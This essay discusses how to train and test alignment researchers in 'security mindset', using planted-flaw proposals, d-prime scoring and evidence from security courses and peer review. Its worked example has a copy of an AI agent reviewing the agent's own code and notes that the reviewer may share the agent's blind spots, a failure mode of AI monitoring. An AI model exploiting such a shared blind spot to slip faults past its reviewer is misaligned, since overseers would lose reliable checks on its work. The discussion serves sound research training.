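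tsvibt, in *abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025), would have newcomers spend far more time on the hard problem itself. The writer, who has done research at MIRI and worked on alignment for about ten years, recommends playing builder and breaker perhaps five or ten times as much as people otherwise would. They should break five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two of their own and break those too.

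tsvibt thinks beginners should mostly criticise complete proposals for a safe and useful AI. If they examine only one component, they won't learn about "shell games", in which a proposal seems to solve the hard part but has only moved it somewhere else. He also thinks researchers who restrict themselves to tidy experimental or mathematical questions are choosing what is easy to study over where the answers are likely to be. He would probably expect people to learn little from the cleaning robot, since he considers even a chess program too simple to teach them much about minds.

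After a proposal fails, tsvibt wants people to generalise boldly, for example by claiming that "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then to look for arguments against their own claim. This is good practice in deep security because it pushes the breaker to find the cause of a failure. But the direct way to disprove such a claim is to produce a proposal that works without X, and nobody has one. A trainee could also make a bold claim about small reward functions, where one successful run might be enough to prove her wrong.

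The post openly offers its advice without evidence, and tsvibt doesn't know whether the people he mentored benefited. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, ten times as much practice without reliable feedback could make people much more confident without making them more skilled. tsvibt may still be right to criticise easy problems, because trainees who practise only where they can check the answer may never meet the difficulties that matter.

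### Does the skill transfer?

None of the work described here trained people on checkable problems and then tested whether they got better at criticising alignment proposals, and the nearest evidence isn't encouraging. Arnold practised giving accurate probabilities on a set of training questions and got good at it within a couple of hours, but the skill didn't transfer very well to questions he cared about. He is only one person, but Kahneman and Klein also think skill usually has narrow limits. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors who are good with figures such as unpaid bills may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The Maryland contests gave a hint of similar limits on what security courses teach.

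Kahneman and Klein regard skilled intuition as a form of recognition, which suggests that a trainee can use what she learned from one problem only if the next contains a pattern she has seen before. Practising on reward functions should therefore help her more than practising on ciphers, because both the cleaning robot and many alignment plans involve a search that exploits the gap between what people measure and what they want. She would still have to recognise the gap when nobody has told her what is being measured. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, so a good record with toy robots might also make her too sure of her opinions about superhuman AI.

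Some methods don't require trained intuition. Klein invented the "premortem", in which a team describes its plan, imagines that it has ended in disaster, and takes two minutes to write down why. The idea is that people think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. The team still has to decide which criticisms are right.

AI researchers face the same question about their systems. Bowkis and colleagues consider training AI agents on tasks that people can check, in the hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. They regard this as an unsolved problem because nobody can directly measure how well an agent does on those tasks.

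Researchers could at least test whether skill transfers from one checkable subject to another. They could randomly assign half of 60 newcomers to practise on ciphers and faulty proofs, and the other half to spend the same time reading about alignment. Everyone would then predict which flaws training will exploit in ten unfamiliar reward functions. If the practice didn't improve these predictions, it would be hard to believe that it helps people criticise plans for AI that doesn't exist yet. A positive result would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the skill transfers to those plans, which is a bigger step.

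## How could a mentor tell whether a trainee has acquired the skill?

A mentor can watch what a trainee does when somebody presents a plan, or give her a test with known answers. Yudkowsky suggests several signs to watch for, but people who lack the skill can show them too. A randomised trial could show whether a training method works on average, but not whether a particular trainee has learned to find false assumptions or has only learned which objections people in the field like to hear.

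### Signs in conversation

In MIRI's dialogue about merchant drones, Coral has never met Mr. Topaz, but she concludes from Amber's account of his reply about the drones that he can't do security. Her rule is that people who don't show ordinary paranoia unprompted can't do security at all. She admits that Amber may have misrepresented him, but thinks her guess is a good one because the skill is so rare.

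The rule works better for ruling out trainees who lack deep security than for identifying those who have it. Suppose that 5 per cent of trainees have deep security and always raise failures unprompted, and that 40 per cent of the others also raise them unprompted. Then only about 12 per cent of the trainees who raise failures unprompted would have deep security. The rest may include people who have read a lot of published criticism and people who expect most things to go wrong.

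A course about breaking plans also makes it hard to see what a trainee would notice unprompted, because everyone there knows that objections are welcome. A mentor could instead ask for, say, a summary of the plan or an estimate of its cost, and see whether the trainee mentions the flaw anyway. If she doesn't, she may still have noticed it and been too polite or unsure to speak. Yudkowsky worries about readers who have the ability but are too underconfident to develop it. The mentor should therefore ask her afterwards, in writing, whether anything bothered her.

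Another sign is that the trainee can predict an expert's objection before hearing it. In MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Coral says that people without ordinary paranoia make strange guesses when she asks what flaw she might point out. For example, the inventor of a hopeless cipher suggests that somebody could sabotage his code, or that the computer might spontaneously disobey its programming. She compares this to failing an Ideological Turing Test, which requires stating an opponent's view well enough to pass for a supporter.

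A mentor can check a trainee's prediction against what the expert goes on to say, but the trainee may succeed by learning the expert's habits, which is what Wentworth's "shoulder John" exercise taught. Suppose a mentor objects to 12 out of 20 plans because the training data can't distinguish two motives. A trainee who always predicts this objection will be right 60 per cent of the time without reading the plans. The mentor could learn more by including plans to which his favourite objection doesn't apply, or by asking the trainee to predict an expert she hasn't studied. Neither test would show whether she can find a flaw that the expert misses.

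Yudkowsky sets a higher standard in his list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal. He writes that he worked them out "using the null string as input", meaning an empty piece of text, so nobody had to argue him into noticing the difficulties. He finds it hard to be hopeful about people who waited for someone else to persuade them. In his view, being able to write the list without prompting would make someone a core alignment researcher, but reading it and agreeing isn't enough. He thinks this ability is probably related to security mindset, but he doesn't understand how it works or how to train it in other people.

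New trainees can hardly take that test now, because the list is public and mentors assign it as reading. Nobody can check what a person had worked out before reading it. The standard also comes close to treating agreement as competence, because a researcher who studied the same questions and concluded that most of the difficulties are manageable would fail even if she was right. Yudkowsky does say that some of his analysis is bound to be mistaken, and that others may have known it all but been unable to write it up. A mentor can still test whether trainees find problems on their own by giving them new plans that nobody has criticised in public.

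### A test that includes sound plans

Each of these signs rewards a trainee for objecting, and none penalises her for objecting to a good plan. The test described here is a suggested way to correct that, and it has no track record.

The mentor prepares 40 short proposals that the trainee hasn't seen. Twenty contain a planted flaw, and the other 20 are sound only in the sense that their conclusions follow from their stated assumptions. The trainee writes down whether each argument fails, and where, before discussing it with anyone.

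One flawed proposal might concern a company where an AI agent writes software and a second copy of the same model reviews every change. Engineers wrote 100 faulty changes by hand, and the reviewer caught 98 of them. The proposal's conclusion is that the reviewer will catch about 98 per cent of the agent's own faults, which doesn't follow because a copy of the agent may miss the same faults the agent does.

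A sound version would need only small changes. An outside audit has found every fault in a month of the agent's work, and engineers have drawn 100 of those faults at random. The reviewer again catches 98. The proposal states that neither the models nor the kind of work will change, and concludes that the reviewer will probably miss fewer than 7 per cent of future faults. Two misses in 100 support this conclusion with 95 per cent confidence. A trainee who objects that the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots has raised a false alarm, because the test result already includes the effect of any shared blind spots.

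If the mentor writes a sound and a flawed version of every proposal and shows each trainee only one, trainees can't learn to spot the flawed ones by their subject or style. This doubles the mentor's work, but it also lets him check objections, since a good objection to the flawed version should not apply to the sound one.

Calling any proposal sound is difficult because deep security includes doubting what other people have assumed. A trainee might reject the second proposal because she doesn't believe the company will leave its models unchanged, and with a real plan that could be the most useful objection anyone raises. The mentor should therefore ask her whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions and, separately, which assumption she would least like to rely on. Only a wrong answer to the first question should count as a false alarm.

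### Comparing two trainees

Suppose trainee A calls 18 of the 20 flawed proposals broken, but also 15 of the 20 sound ones. Trainee B calls 14 of the flawed proposals broken and only 3 of the sound ones. The table also includes someone who answers "broken" every time.

| | Trainee A | Trainee B | Always "broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals flagged, out of 20 | 18 | 14 | 20 |
| Sound proposals flagged, out of 20 | 15 | 3 | 20 |
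| Correct answers, out of 40 | 23 | 31 | 20 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 1.2 | 4.7 | 1 |
| Expected correct answers per 100 if 95 are flawed | 87 | 71 | 95 |

A catches more flaws than B, but a mentor learns little from her objections. She is only 1.2 times as likely to flag a flawed proposal as a sound one (0.90 ÷ 0.75), while B is 4.7 times as likely (0.70 ÷ 0.15). If half of all proposals are flawed, an objection from A should raise the mentor's estimate of the chance that a proposal is flawed from 50 to 55 per cent, while one from B should raise it to 82 per cent.

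Psychologists often measure this ability with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well people can tell two things apart, separately from how readily they say "yes". The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of flawed proposals that the trainee flags, F is the share of sound ones she flags, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who flags flawed and sound proposals equally often scores zero. A scores 1.28 − 0.67, or about 0.6, and B scores 0.52 − (−1.04), or about 1.6.

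B may be the better choice even for a mentor who fears missing a fatal flaw, because she could lower her threshold for objecting. On the usual assumptions behind d′, if she raised as many false alarms as A, she would catch about 99 per cent of the flawed proposals, against A's 90. Telling a trainee to object more often is much easier than teaching her to distinguish good plans from bad ones.

The last row of the table shows why the mentor can't just count correct verdicts on real proposals. If 95 per cent of the proposals fail, a person who always says "broken" is right 95 per cent of the time without knowing anything about them. Ranking people this way would put that person at the top and B at the bottom.

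The same base rate limits how much B can help a builder. If she finds nothing wrong with a real proposal, the chance that it is flawed falls only from 95 to 87 per cent, so her failure to object would be a poor reason to go ahead with something dangerous.

Forty proposals are also too few to rank two people with confidence. If A and B were equally good and their answers were independent, chance would produce a gap in d′ at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. The mentor would need about 75 proposals to bring that down to 5 per cent, assuming both trainees kept flagging at the same rates.

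### How deep does the objection go?

A trainee can catch a planted flaw and still show only ordinary paranoia in her objection. About the first code-review proposal, she might write that the agent could hide a fault in a programming language that the reviewer reads badly. That may be true, but the company can fix it by allowing only one language. A better objection would be that the reviewer may miss the same faults as the agent because they are the same model.

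To measure the difference, the mentor can prepare a series of patched versions before he reads any answers, with each version keeping the earlier patches:

1. The agent may use only one programming language.
2. The reviewer gets more time.
3. The reviewer checks every change three times.
4. Engineers test the reviewer on 1,000 handwritten faults instead of 100.

The objection about languages defeats none of these versions, so it scores zero. The objection about shared blind spots scores four, because the reviewer is still a copy of the agent and nobody has measured how well it catches the agent's faults. The order of the patches can affect the scores, so every trainee should get the same patches in the same order.

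A vague objection can also score four. "Tests don't always predict what happens in practice" still applies after every patch, but it also applies to the sound version, where the conclusion does follow. An objection should get credit for depth only if it distinguishes the flawed version from the sound one.

For a separate score, the trainee restates the failed assumption as a neutral fact, as Coral asked Amber to do with her passwords. "The reviewer isn't reliable enough" wouldn't qualify, but "The reviewer catches the agent's own faults at the same rate as handwritten ones" would, because the company could measure it. The mentor can check the answer by adding it to the proposal as an assumption. If the argument now works, the trainee has found what was missing. If it still fails, she has only found a related point that is doubtful.

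These scores should stay separate from d′, because a combined mark would hide which kind of practice a trainee needs. One trainee might give deep objections to four proposals and miss the other 16, while another might catch nearly all of them but raise only problems that a builder could patch in an afternoon.

### What it takes to build a test

Computer security teachers have a validated test called the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory, which consists of 25 multiple-choice questions for students who have finished a first course. A concept inventory checks whether students understand the main ideas of a subject, and its usual purpose is to compare ways of teaching. Sherman, Herman and colleagues (2020), in *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity*, describe how they built this one. They asked 33 experts to propose topics and rate them over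 several rounds, until the group settled on five concepts:

- identifying vulnerabilities and failures
- identifying attacks
- devising a defence
- identifying the security goals
- identifying likely targets and attackers

They also interviewed students about realistic situations and used their misconceptions as wrong answers. In one situation, Bob gets an e-mail from his manager, Alice, who is abroad. She says the airline has lost her luggage and asks him to send the technical specifications of a new product. Some students suggested simply e-mailing them. Others wanted to check that the message came from Alice, but would then have sent the specifications unencrypted.

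All five concepts concern adversarial thinking, so the inventory mostly tests ordinary paranoia. But one question comes close to testing deep security. Students must choose the best way for a law firm that keeps client records on its local network to stop a rival firm from reading them. The correct answer was to disconnect the network from the Internet, but many students chose a state-of-the-art firewall with an intrusion-detection system. A firewall has to work against every outside attack, and disconnecting the network removes the need to assume that it will. Poulsen, Herman and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory*, found that this question separated strong students from weak ones better than any other. However, a student could also get it right by remembering that physical barriers often beat digital ones.

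Writing questions with one defensible answer was hard. Experts who disagreed with the official answer had usually added an assumption that the question didn't state. The team also made mistakes. For a more advanced test, it described a company whose computers could connect to the office network or the accounting network, but never to both at once. The team intended the answer to be that this prevents accounting data from leaking out, but later realised that it doesn't. A mentor writing "sound" alignment proposals should expect similar mistakes, and should have several people try to break each proposal before he uses it.

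Sherman and colleagues suggest checking any multiple-choice exam by having people answer it from the answer choices alone. If they do much better than chance, the exam is defective. A mentor could similarly remove the central argument from each proposal and ask a colleague to guess which ones are flawed. If the colleague does well, something in the wording is giving the answers away.

The multiple-choice format would suit a mentor less well. Thinking of a vulnerability is often harder than recognising one, so listing a clever attack among the options can give away the answer. Written answers avoid this problem, but somebody has to judge them.

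A good test is also expensive. The project's whole budget comes to $21,756 for each of the 50 questions on its two tests, although most of the money went to other research. At that price, 40 alignment proposals would cost about $870,000, and a trainee could use each one only once. A mentor working alone will have to settle for a much rougher test.

Despite this work, a mentor still can't learn much about one person from the inventory. Poulsen and colleagues gave it to 354 students at 29 institutions and found that it was reasonably consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is the highest). Consistency means that students who do well on some questions tend to do well on others, which could also be true of a test that measured the wrong thing. The team had no other validated test of conceptual understanding to compare it with, and hadn't tried it on students before a course. For students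 of roughly average ability, the score was within half a standard deviation of their true level about two times in three, which is good enough for comparing large classes. Employers told the team that they wanted a test to use in hiring, but the team neither designed nor validated the inventory for that.

### Finding planted errors in medical papers

Journals have given their reviewers a version of the planted-flaw test. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review, describes an experiment with more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers, and reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of them on average. According to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*, no reviewer in several such studies found every error, and some found none. A trainee who misses most of the planted flaws may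 therefore be no worse than a working expert.

The mentor also shouldn't rely on the trainee's feeling that she has improved. Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, gave 78 trainee neurologists a series of papers, each with ten planted errors. A random half were supposed to discuss their reviews with a mentor. Afterwards, the mentored group agreed more strongly that the exercise had improved their understanding of research methods (3.7 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). But neither their final reviews nor their scores on a knowledge test were significantly better. Only 44 people finished the last review, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

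Knowledge scores fell in both groups, by about 11 percentage points overall. The final test used different questions from the first, so it may just have been harder. A mentor who tests trainees before and after training can avoid this problem by preparing two sets of proposals and having half of the trainees start with each set.

The mentor should also test the trainee again later. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* describes popular workshops that didn't lead to better reviews, and a self-teaching package that helped reviewers find slightly more errors, though this benefit was gone after six months. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no overall effect of training on report quality, although the results varied a lot between trials. Reviewing a medical paper isn't the same as criticising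 an alignment plan, but these results are a good reason to doubt a course whose only evidence of success is that people enjoyed it.

Checklists make the skill harder to judge, because a trainee may do well only by following one. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 beginners took an online lesson and then used a tool that guided them through nine aspects of a clinical trial report. They classified an average of 6.4 aspects correctly, compared with 5.0 for the journals' usual reviewers, with two specialists supplying the correct answers. A mentor who mainly wants better criticism should probably hand out a checklist, but he has to test trainees without one to learn whether they can notice a problem that nobody has listed.

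### Who can judge the answers?

The mentor needs only the answer key to count how many flawed and how many sound proposals a trainee flagged. But he needs some of the skill himself to judge an unexpected objection, or how deep an objection goes. Yudkowsky doubts that people without the skill can recognise it in others.

He bases this on what Coral calls the Design Paradox, which she attributes to the programmer and investor Paul Graham. People with good taste in design can recognise it in others, but most heads of large companies lack it and so can't tell whom to hire. If Samsung tried to hire its own Steve Jobs, she says, it would get someone good at pretending to be Steve Jobs to an executive who couldn't tell the difference.

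Coral expects the same thing to happen in security. In MIRI's drone dialogue, she imagines a sober-looking project leader who tells investors that his system will reject more than nine thousand common passwords. He shows 36 of them on a slide, and the investors are especially impressed when one investor sees her own password there. They mistake his ordinary paranoia for the whole skill. In his list of lethal difficulties, Yudkowsky similarly claims that funders of alignment work can't tell good work from bad unless he is looking over their shoulders.

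A mentor with only ordinary paranoia might pass the trainees who think like him. The Design Paradox gives outsiders no way to tell who has the skill. When Amber asks how Coral knows she isn't overrating herself, Coral warns against excessive modesty but offers no evidence of her ability.

The claim is probably too strong as well, since a judge can often check a specific counterexample that he would never have found. He will have more trouble with a fluent answer that leaves out the main problem, because he has to notice the omission.

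Blind marking would remove some of the project leader's advantage. In the study of trainee neurologists, two of the researchers marked the reviews without knowing who had written them or which group the writers were in. A judge who marks alignment objections blind can't favour his own students, confident speakers or people with impressive employers. But he can still give full marks to an answer that repeats a mistake he makes himself.

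Using several judges helps only if they are usually right and make different mistakes. Suppose each judge has a 70 per cent chance of marking an objection correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority of five will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If they all learned from the same mentor and make the same mistakes, five judges are no better than one. And if the flaw is so subtle that each judge has only a 40 per cent chance of marking it correctly, a majority of five will be right about 32 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky fears this last situation, in which adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right.

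The mentor should measure how often his judges agree, but the raw figure can be misleading. If two judges each accept 90 out of 100 objections, they would agree on about 82 by chance, so agreeing on 84 would mean very little. Judges might also agree far more often than chance only because they had read the same things.

Disagreement between judges can be just as hard to interpret. If two reviewers each find 2.6 of nine errors at random, their lists will share less than one error on average, even though both lists are correct. The mentor should therefore ask the judges whether a particular objection works, rather than compare lists of what each noticed unaided. The separate lists are still useful for finding flaws. At that rate, seven independent reviewers would together find about 90 per cent of the errors, though more reviewers would be needed if some errors were especially hard to see.

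A better safeguard is to test the judges too. The mentor could mix 20 sound objections and 20 fluent but empty ones into the trainees' anonymous answers, and see whether each judge can tell the sound ones from the empty ones. He should stop using the marks of anyone who prefers the empty ones. The added objections would have to come from cases with a settled answer, such as the image-recognition defences that later attacks broke. A judge could judge all of them correctly and still be wrong about a plan for controlling an AI that nobody has built.
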